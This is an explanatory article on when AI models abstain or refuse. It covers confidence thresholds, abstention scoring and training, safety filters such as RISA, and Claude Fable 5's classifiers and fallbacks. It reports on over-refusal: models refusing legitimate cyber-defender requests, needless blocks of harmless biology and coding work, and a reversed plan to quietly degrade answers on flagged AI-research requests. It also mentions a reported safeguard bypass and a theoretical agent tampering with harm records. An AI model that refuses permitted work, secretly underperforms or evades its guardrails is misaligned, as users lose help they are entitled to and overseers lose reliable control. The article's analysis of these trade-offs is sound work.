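| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 38.6% |

The prompt urged caution, and a different prompt might produce different thresholds. GPT-4o's threshold of 77% is also doubtful, because the published coefficients for confidence alone put it at 2.746/4.871, or 56%, and adding question difficulty, which had little effect, should not have raised it that much. Gemma's reported accuracy of 60.5% on answered questions fits only if the "wrong" and "abstained" figures were swapped.

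Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. For GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any of these other factors. But confidence alone left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, scoring 0.106 on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction).

The extra caution also prevented many correct answers. Per 1,000 questions, GPT-4o gave 229 fewer wrong answers in phase 2 but also 337 fewer right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. DeepSeek gave 281 fewer wrong answers and 539 fewer right ones. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, abstained too rarely, on only 4% of questions. Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis, so their conclusions cover only models that use the option to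 abstain.

### Changing confidence from the inside

To test whether low confidence causes abstention or only correlates with it, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering in phase 3, changing Gemma's internal activations while it answered. They picked 25 questions where Gemma gave its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and 25 where the gap was small. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a "high confidence" direction, which they added or subtracted while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

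Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The steering direction came partly from the probability of abstaining, so it may also carry a simple tendency to pick the fifth option.

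Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability moving between abstaining and the real answers, and 26% from a change in the decision rule. The 67% is less informative than it seems because Gemma always chose the most probable option, so a measure that includes the probability of abstaining is close to a measure of the choice itself.

Steering also improved accuracy only slightly. Gemma's answers were correct 53.7% of the time when it answered 93% of the questions, and 59.2% of the time when it answered a third of the questions.

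One reason may be that models also use a weaker signal of whether they are right. Kumaran and colleagues asked each model separately how likely its phase 1 answer was to be right. These ratings helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for token probability. But they barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probability.

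### Following an instructed threshold

In phase 4, the prompt told the models to judge their confidence silently and answer only if it was above a stated threshold. Kumaran and colleagues varied this threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. For each model, they calculated the instructed threshold at which it would abstain half the time:

$$T_{50} = \text{shift} + \text{scale} \times \text{confidence}$$

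again with an adjustment for difficulty. A model that follows the instruction exactly has a shift of 0 and a scale of 1, so at 80% confidence its $T_{50}$ is 80%.

| Model | Scale | Shift | Policy temperature | $T_{50}$ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% |

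GPT-4o followed the instruction least closely. When it is 80% confident and the prompt requires 60% confidence, it should answer, but according to the fitted curve it abstains about 61% of the time.

The last column applies to the hardest questions, those that GPT-4o never got right in 20 attempts. DeepSeek looks almost perfect there, and Kumaran and colleagues describe it as well calibrated. But for a question of average difficulty, the published coefficients give a $T_{50}$ of about 62% for Gemma, 70% for Qwen and 96% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek therefore answers typical questions too readily, since at 80% confidence it would still answer half the time when told to require 96%.

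Each 10-point rise in the confidence threshold in the prompt made GPT-4o's answers only about 1.1 percentage points more accurate. Asking for 90% confidence therefore doesn't ensure that 90% of the answers are right.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one with the highest abstention rate at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's row in the table therefore shows its results with a carefully chosen prompt.

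### A scoring rule that rewards abstention

Models may guess too often because of how developers grade them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, its expected score for answering is

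$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$, so answering is worthwhile only above the target. This rule is Chow's rule on a different scale, with the penalty for abstaining set to $1-t$.

At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper gives the penalty as 2 points, which corresponds to a target of 67%. With the 3-point penalty, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and a model that is 70% sure loses 0.2 points on average.

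Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the same rule with a target of zero, so it rewards guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one abstains on those 40 questions and the other guesses, the first scores 60 and the second averages 64, so the guesser ranks higher. At a 75% target, each wrong answer loses 3 points, and the guesser would average 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

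Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They want these benchmarks to change, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside them. Stating the confidence target also makes comparisons fairer. A model that knows the target can adjust its caution, whereas under a hidden penalty its score depends partly on whether its caution happens to match the penalty. They argue for this scoring but don't test whether training on it works.

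### Training models to follow a stated target

Explicit Risk Thresholding, an early attempt at such training, gave the model a different target with each question and penalised errors accordingly, but the model's error rate stayed much the same whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a common step in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

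Suppose four of eight attempts are wrong and four abstain, with abstentions scoring 0. At a 50% target, each wrong answer scores −1, so every score is 0.5 above or below the average. At a 90% target, each wrong answer scores −9, so every score is 4.5 above or below the average. The usual algorithm divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which gives +1 and −1 in both cases. This removes the effect of the larger penalty, so training does little to make the model respond differently to the two targets.

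He and colleagues leave out the division. To stop the huge penalties near 100% from dominating training, they gradually shrink all the rewards at high targets. This doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, which depends only on the ratio of the rewards.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way did respond to the target. Averaged over eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on answered questions from 68% to 81%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that wrong answers fell from 26% of all questions to 10%, and right answers from 55% to 41%. The model lost nearly one right answer for each error it avoided. That is worthwhile at a 90% target, where an error loses nine points, but not for a user who considers an error no worse than a missing answer.

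The trade-off was better on competition mathematics, where low targets removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones. Training also barely reduced the models' accuracy. With a target of zero, which means the model should always answer, the 4-billion-parameter model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training. A 30-billion-parameter model got about 64% right with either kind of training.

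The method failed on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the larger model could answer only 8% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell short of the target by 36.8 percentage points on average, while a model that got everything wrong would fall short by 45. Ordinary training gave almost the same shortfall, 37.2 points. The new training made the model abstain more often on these questions, but it was still usually wrong when it answered.

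Another approach trains the model to report its confidence and leaves the threshold to a separate program. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score for stated confidence to the usual reward for a correct answer. A comparison of the two approaches by He and colleagues used Kalai's scoring, with the points scaled down at high targets. The confidence-reporting model scored higher at 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214), and the target-following model scored higher at 30 billion (0.261 against 0.236). Following a target directly therefore has no consistent advantage in score, but it needs no separate program.

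### Predicting their own refusals

Models may also be able to predict whether they will refuse a request as harmful. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 5, then gave them the same request in a new conversation. Each request had three wordings, and the topics ranged from fraud to weapons.

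All four models could usually tell the requests they would refuse from those they would answer. The table uses the measure $d'$ from the first section, where 0 means a model could not tell the two apart. "Borderline" covers requests that the model refused in some wordings but not others. The two borderline figures are for requests the model mostly answered and requests it mostly refused.

| Model | $d'$ | Accuracy, all requests | Accuracy, borderline | Accuracy at top confidence | Share at top confidence |
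|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7% | 77.8% / 78.8% | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0% | 75.0% / 75.0% | 96.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9% | 66.0% / 69.1% | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0% | 55.6% / 66.7% | 76.3% | 79.1% |

Discrimination dropped sharply near the refusal boundary, with GPT-5.2's $d'$ falling from 1.78 for requests it consistently answered to 0.51 for those it mostly answered. Each request had three wordings, and the model typically refused one or two of the three when a request was borderline. For these requests, always predicting the more common outcome would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did no better than that, while the Claude models did somewhat better.

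Gondil reports the 98.3% accuracy as a result for well-calibrated models, but only Sonnet 4.5 achieved it. Based on the published figures, sending the 15% of its predictions made without top confidence to a person would catch about two thirds of its errors. The same policy would catch only a fifth of GPT-5.2's errors, because the other 80% came with top confidence. Llama was less accurate when it was most confident, getting 76% of those predictions right and about 94% of the rest.

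These figures count partial refusals as refusals, such as when a model declines one part of a request and helps with another. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%. The study also didn't measure whether the refusals were justified, and a model that predicts its refusals perfectly may still refuse the wrong requests.

### Abstaining when documents are defective

Many systems give a model documents to answer from, and the model should abstain if they don't support an answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested over 30 models on this. (The paper calls abstention "refusal", and its benchmark is unrelated to the protein-design test of the same name.) The benchmark starts with questions that leading models could answer, then introduces defects such as two conflicting revenue figures or a missing name. Models should still answer when the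 defect is slight, but abstain when it is moderate or severe.

With one document per question, Claude 4 Sonnet did best, abstaining for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for it. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. GPT-4o was too cautious on single documents. It missed only 4.3% of the cases where it should have abstained, but it abstained on more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those questions had slight defects by design, so the rate on ordinary documents is probably lower.

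When Muhamed and colleagues asked for confidence levels, the models reported maximum confidence in more than 73% of responses, although only 40% to 69% were correct. A threshold on stated confidence would have little effect, since most responses would pass even the strictest one. Calibration error ranged from 0.226 to 0.519 on abstentions and from 0.406 to 0.580 on answers. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, improved its abstention accuracy by less than one percentage point.

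### How far to trust a threshold in a prompt

The steering and training experiments are strong evidence that abstention is related to confidence. But models are least consistent on cases close to the threshold, where the threshold matters most. Some of this weakness comes from how researchers choose borderline cases. Gondil defined them by inconsistent behaviour, which is necessarily hard to predict, and Muhamed and colleagues deliberately made their slight defects subtle. The gradual switch in Kumaran and colleagues' results is harder to attribute to the choice of cases, because it appeared on ordinary factual questions.

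GPT-4o's results give a rough idea of how much this can reduce accuracy. In phase 2, it answered 43% of the questions and got 69% of those right. If a developer had instead kept the 43% of its phase 1 answers with the highest token probabilities, about 82% of those would have been right. This estimate is based on an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 and assumes that the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. An external threshold is therefore likely to work better when a developer can read token probabilities.

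When only the model's text is available, a threshold in the prompt can still be useful, but the developer should treat the number as a setting to tune. For instance, to get GPT-4o to answer at least half the time when it is 80% confident, the developer would have to set the threshold in the prompt to about 46%. The developer can choose the number using labelled questions, like any other threshold, and check it again whenever the model or the prompt's wording changes.

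## How do safety filters balance missed harm against needless blocking?

A safety filter usually combines fixed rules for obvious cases, a learned score for the rest, one or two thresholds, and an action for each range of scores. The action matters as much as the thresholds. An operator can refuse a flagged request, send it to a reviewer, or pass it to a less capable model (a fallback). A needless fallback is usually less bad for the user than a needless refusal, so an operator who uses fallbacks can reasonably flag more requests.

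### RISA: checking the model's first response

Most filters act on a score alone. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that also considers the model's response. It checks whether the response is a refusal and intervenes only when the response conflicts with strong evidence from the request.

1. Fixed rules look for patterns in the request, such as a sensitive word in a clearly harmless context. A matching rule sets the score to 0.05 if the model should answer or 0.95 if it should refuse. When several rules match, direct signs of harm take priority.
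2. If no rule matches, a probe reads the model's activations at the last token of the request. Platt scaling converts its output to a score between 0 and 1.
3. If the activations are unusually far from those of the training prompts, RISA ignores the probe and keeps the response. The cut-off is the distance that 99% of one calibration set falls within.
4. RISA compares the score with two thresholds and acts as follows.

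| Score | The model answered | The model refused |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the allow threshold | Keep the answer | Ask the model to try again |
| Between the thresholds | Keep the answer | Keep the refusal |
| At or above the refusal threshold | Replace it with a fixed refusal | Keep the refusal |

To set the thresholds, Chang and colleagues used a second calibration set of 100 harmful prompts and 75 harmless ones on sensitive topics. They applied a conformal rule with a 5% error limit to each group. If RISA scores every prompt, the allow threshold goes just below the fifth-lowest harmful score, and the refusal threshold goes just above the third-highest harmless score. On average over calibration sets, at most 5/101 of harmful prompts then fall in the allow range and at most 3/76 of harmless ones fall in the refusal range. If the two thresholds are in the wrong order, RISA swaps them,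 which makes it intervene less.

The resulting allow thresholds were 0.39 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.57 for both Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. The refusal thresholds were between 0.63 and 0.70. Under the cost-ratio rule, a threshold of 0.70 would imply that a missed harm is less than half as bad as a needless refusal. But 57% of the calibration prompts were harmful, far more than in ordinary traffic. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful and the harmless ones resembled the calibration prompts, a score of 0.70 would correspond to about a 0.2% chance of harm. The same threshold would then imply that a missed harm is about 570 times as bad as a needless refusal.

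The table shows the share of prompts refused before and after Chang and colleagues added RISA. HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer contain prompts that a model should refuse.

| Model | HarmBench | Do-Not-Answer | XSTest, harmful | OR-Bench, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68% → 90% | 63% → 86% | 81% → 93% | 26% → 24% | 12% → 15% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67% → 98% | 50% → 94% | 81% → 96% | 4% → 8% | 4% → 14% |
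| Qwen3 4B | 77% → 95% | 55% → 92% | 78% → 93% | 55% → 46% | 7% → 13% |

RISA made the models refuse more harmful prompts, but that did not always reduce harm. On HarmBench, the share of unsafe responses fell from 29% to 2% for Llama and from 20% to 7% for Qwen2.5. On Do-Not-Answer, that share was already between 0% and 3% without RISA, because the models usually gave a safe response even when they didn't refuse. Most of the extra refusals there replaced responses that were already safe, although each one still raised the "correct refusal" rate.

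Only two of the six changes on harmless prompts were statistically significant. Qwen3 improved on OR-Bench, and Llama got worse on XSTest. Some of Llama's decline came from the rules, which should have covered only clear cases. They matched 5 of the 100 harmless XSTest prompts, and using the rules alone raised Llama's refusals from 4 to 9, so all five matches were apparently mistakes.

RISA interfered less with answers to ordinary questions. It changed none of the models' answers to a set of school mathematics problems. On 3,153 science and mathematics questions, it turned 47 of Qwen2.5's answers, 5 of Llama's and 2 of Qwen3's into refusals.

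### Why a wrong refusal is harder to undo

To correct a harmful answer, RISA only has to detect it and substitute a fixed refusal. To correct a wrong refusal, it has to detect the mistake, and then the model has to produce an answer. If $q$ is the chance that RISA detects the wrong refusal and $\rho$ is the chance that the second attempt is an answer, the chance of a correction is

$$p = q\rho$$

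For a harmful answer, the second step always succeeds, so $p = q$.

RISA also detected wrong refusals less reliably than answers to harmful prompts. It imposed a refusal on 191 of the 197 HarmBench prompts that the three models initially answered. It selected only 110 of their 167 initial refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts for another attempt, and 7 of 29 on XSTest.

The second attempts often failed. RISA selected 84 of Qwen3's refusals on OR-Bench, but retrying them reduced refusals by only about 20 out of 200 prompts. That puts $\rho$ at roughly a quarter and $p$ at about 19%. These estimates are approximate because RISA and the evaluation used different methods to recognise refusals. One likely reason for the failures is that the same model makes the second attempt, with an added prompt about safety.

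Raising the refusal threshold didn't solve the problem. Chang and colleagues tested values from 0.70 to 0.95, with the allow threshold fixed at 0.15:

| Model | Do-Not-Answer prompts refused | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83% → 73% | 26% → 25% | 15% → 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93% → 76% | 8% → 5% | 14% → 11% |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% → 81% | 54% → 53% | 15% → 13% |

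Refusals of harmless prompts barely fell, because many came from the model itself, and a refusal threshold can't reverse those. The rules also give a score of 0.95, so their mistakes remained at every setting. For Qwen3, the allow threshold mattered more. The model refused 53% to 54% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts with that threshold at 0.15, compared with 46% at the calibrated value of 0.57.

### Fallback and Claude Fable 5's safety margin

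Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows the same trade-off in a product with many users. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use because it is skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. On the launch page, Anthropic described guard models, which it calls classifiers, for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

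The option of falling back to a weaker model changes where the thresholds should lie, much as human review does. Suppose an operator assigns a loss of 99 to a missed harm, 1 to a needless refusal and 0.2 to a needless fallback, and the weaker model causes 5% of the harm that the stronger one would. Expected loss is then lowest if the operator allows requests with less than about a 0.2% chance of harm, uses the fallback up to about 14%, and refuses the rest. Without a fallback, the operator would refuse everything above 1%. Many users who would have been refused now get an answer, but those whose requests score between 0.2% and 1% get a weaker answer than before.

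Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin". The margin catches harmful requests that look slightly safer than they are. It also limits the damage when someone gets a little past the classifier, because what they reach first is probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

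Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. The company justified this by the possibility of a catastrophe, such as a biological weapon, and by the faster release it allowed. Narrowing the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months, including for users with no interest in biology.

### How often did the filter intervene?

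At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Another figure, about 0.03% of traffic, applies only to the safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models. The blogger thezvi quotes it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* from the first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests. Anthropic revised its account of that safeguard on 11 June.

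The two figures cover different safeguards and count different things, so they don't conflict. A session can contain many requests. If 5% of sessions had one flagged request and every session had 20 requests, the classifiers would have flagged 0.25% of requests. The session figure is often more informative for users, since a single flag can affect the rest of the session. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a flagged conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

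Neither figure is a false positive rate, because both include requests that the filter was right to flag. An average over all sessions also doesn't show which fields the filter intervened in most. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The gap implies that the safeguards blocked roughly four in ten questions.

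The same article gives a rough idea of how much a fallback lowers performance. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards redirected to it. The two groups contained different tasks, so the difference isn't a clean measure of the fallback's effect, but it is much smaller than the loss from refusing the redirected tasks.

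### Complaints and a stricter cybersecurity filter

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch. The same question worked normally a day later.

The safeguard on frontier model development caused a larger dispute, because Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less effective on flagged requests without telling the user. The company reversed this within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. But users can't report a false positive they never see, which makes a low rate hard to confirm. Willison welcomed the change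 but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

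Anthropic's tests suggest that this stricter filter prevented little harm, because older and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. But the company also had losses to consider, because Fable 5 was unavailable until 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

it-daily's *False Positives* describes programmers running into fallbacks and blocks during low-level work when their files contained words such as "unsafe" or "hook". Both are ordinary terms in that work, and "unsafe" is a keyword in Rust. Anthropic's classifiers also check files, search results and other material the model reads, so users can trigger a fallback with words they never typed.

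### Moving a threshold, retraining or redrawing the policy

An operator can reduce needless blocking by raising the threshold, retraining the classifier or changing the policy. Raising the threshold usually lets more harmful requests through, whereas retraining can reduce both missed harm and needless blocking. A new policy changes which requests count as harmful. If a pharmacy decides that its chatbot may explain overdose limits, every block on that subject becomes a false positive, even though the filter has not changed.

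For the biology update announced on 7 August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules on what to allow, and described harmless uses in much more detail. After consulting internal and external experts, it produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. The company doesn't mention changing a numerical threshold, but its diagram shows a smaller safety margin, so part of the reduction may come from accepting more risk rather than from distinguishing harmful from harmless requests more accurately.

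In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Everyday health questions, lab results and biology teaching should now rarely cause a fallback. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to the newer Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

Given the size of the reduction, at most about 15% of the original filter's fallbacks were justified under the new policy, assuming the new classifier still catches everything that policy covers. The other 85% or more were unnecessary under that policy and resulted from releasing the model early.

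Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), which covers the September release of Fable 5.1, also mentions 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This is probably the August reduction rather than a second one. The new September figure is for cybersecurity, where Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them. Blocking those searches was correct under the old policy, so some of the improvement comes from a change in what counts as an error.

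### What is known about missed harm

Fewer fallbacks are an improvement only if the filter still catches enough harmful requests. Anthropic said it had verified that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications. It did not publish the share of harmful requests that the classifier missed before or after the update. The outside experts it mentioned commented on the rule changes, which is different from testing the finished filter.

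The outside tests that Anthropic describes came earlier and mostly concerned cybersecurity:

- A public bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, in over 1,000 hours of testing.
- The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test before launch.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the June cybersecurity safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

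None of this shows how well the August biology classifier works.

A basic check would need little data. If a classifier catches all of 299 representative examples of a given kind of harmful request, testers can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of such requests. A stronger check would also include experts who try to disguise their aims, because determined attackers don't send typical requests.

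Outsiders can measure needless blocking more easily than missed harm, since anyone can send harmless questions. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0 did this with multiple-choice exam questions but warned that the results were a snapshot. Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model, so any outside test may soon be out of date.

### How often do models refuse cyber defenders?

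Cybersecurity requests are hard to filter because defenders and attackers ask about the same things. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues, all at the data company Scale AI, studied 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was a false positive. The researchers counted 291 refusals, or 12.2%.

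The models date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The task made an even larger difference:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

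The models studied by Campbell and colleagues (2026) seem to have reacted to requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, even when they contained none of the listed attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload". When the researchers tried to predict refusals, a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for attack words and claims of authorisation. Requests with attack words were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest, and in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale, Campbell blames surface-level word cues. That explanation is doubtful because the study's figures imply that only about 5% of the conversations contained such a word, and that nearly nine in ten refusals came from the others.

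Requests that claimed authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), were refused more often than those that didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). When Campbell and colleagues rewrote these requests to remove the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. They don't report rerunning the original wording, so some of the fall could be chance. The highest refusal rate was 50%, for requests with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, but this figure is very uncertain because the published percentages imply that it comes from only about ten conversations.

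The results also depend on how refusals were counted. A program searched the responses for phrases such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which can easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. In a sample of 200 responses, the program counted 100 refusals and human reviewers counted 70. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but the program also missed some refusals. The published agreement rate implies that it wrongly counted 35 of its 100 refusals and missed 5 among the other 100 responses. Applied to all 2,390 conversations, those error rates would leave the overall refusal rate at about 12%. The rates for individual tasks are less certain, and the one for malware analysis may well be too high.

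### Different thresholds for different users

A typed claim of authorisation is weak evidence because an attacker can make the same claim, but a verified identity is much stronger evidence and can justify a different threshold. Suppose an operator blocks any request with at least a 1% chance of being harmful, and the filter scores only the text. If verification reduces the odds of harm by a factor of 100, a request that scores 20% has only about a 0.25% chance of being harmful when it comes from a verified user. For these users, the operator can raise the threshold on the filter's score from 1% to about 50% and keep the same limit on the actual risk.

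Needless blocks can also be worse for professionals than for students. A student can usually manage with a weaker model's explanation of how a virus enters a cell, but a vaccine laboratory may lose weeks of work. When needless blocks do more damage, the threshold for blocking rises further.

Anthropic lets selected cybersecurity organisations use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. For biology, it planned access with the biology safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones still in place, so that a user trusted in one field isn't automatically trusted in another. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. It also states that the company considers "account trust signals" for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, but doesn't name them.

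Trust scores based on unnamed signals are harder to defend than formal verification. A user who applies to a verification programme knows what it assesses and can supply evidence, but a user with a low trust score may not know the score exists. The signals could also penalise people for having a new account or an unusual field of work, and outsiders can't check whether those signals predict harm.

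Verified accounts can be stolen, and verified employees can misuse their access, so an operator would have to justify the factor of 100 in the example. Identity checks can also be slow or unavailable. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June because it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time.

Another objection is that access may be unequal. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the launch as a further step into "the power politics of frontier AI systems". When a company decides who may use its best model for biology or security, large institutions are likely to qualify more easily than independent researchers or small firms. Even approved users may have to wait for newer models. Anthropic's cybersecurity verification programme covers Opus 5 but not yet Opus 5.5, so a verified defender who wants fewer restrictions has to use the older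 model.

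## What happens when a guardrail assumes the worst plausible case?

The filters described so far compare one estimate of harm with a threshold. That works poorly for an action nobody has tried, because the data may fit several theories of the world that disagree about what the action would do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that keeps all of these theories, weights them by the evidence, and blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it a probability of harm above a threshold $C$.

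A guardrail that assumes the worst plausible case is like a committee of experts that always acts on its most worried member's estimate. If one of the experts is right, even though nobody knows which, the committee can't underestimate the risk. But it can overestimate the risk by a wide margin, and how wide depends on who is on the committee.

### How implausible may a theory be and still count?

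Suppose an agent at the pharmacy wants to delete old customer files to free up disk space. Three theories about the backups fit what it has seen so far:

| Theory | Weight | Probability that deleting does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full backup | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Old backup | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| No backup | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Each weight is a posterior probability, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the theory's prior weight (its weight before any evidence) multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory. The average probability of harm is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.081, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the deletion at $C$ = 0.1.

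A worst-case guardrail needs a rule for which theories count, and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 supplies it. Sort the theories from most to least likely, and let $w_n$ be the weight of the $n$th. That theory counts if

$$w_n \ge \alpha \sum_{m=1}^{n} w_m$$

A theory's weight must be at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and every more likely one. For "old backup" the fraction is 0.3 out of 0.9, or a third, and for "no backup" it is a tenth.

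| $\alpha$ | Theories that count | Worst case | Decision at $C$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Full backup | 0.01 | Allow |
| 0.2 | Full backup, old backup | 0.05 | Allow |
| 0.05 | All three | 0.6 | Block |

A guardrail that assumes the worst plausible case isn't always stricter than one that averages across theories. At $\alpha$ = 0.5, the worst-case guardrail uses only the most likely theory, and its risk estimate is about an eighth of the average.

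If the weights are right, blocking the deletion is a mistake under the cost-ratio rule, because the average of 0.081 is below $C$. But the average would reach 0.1 if "no backup" had a weight of 13% instead of 10%. The main argument for looking at the worst case is that the weights depend on a prior that somebody had to choose, so a difference of three points may mean very little.

Some theories also make identical predictions until it is too late to prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that tracks whether harm has occurred with one that tracks whether anyone has recorded it. While the recording system works, both fit the data equally well and their relative weights stay the same, so an averaged estimate of the harm from tampering with the records would depend on how the prior weighted them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail considers both theories and can block the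 first attempt at tampering, provided tampering counts as harmful under the correct theory.

### What the guarantee requires

The simpler result applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Let $h_i$ be the probability of harm under theory $i$, and let a star mark the true theory. The guardrail finds the theory with the largest product $w_i h_i$, marked here with a tilde, and uses its probability of harm. After enough observations,

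$$h_* \le \tilde h$$

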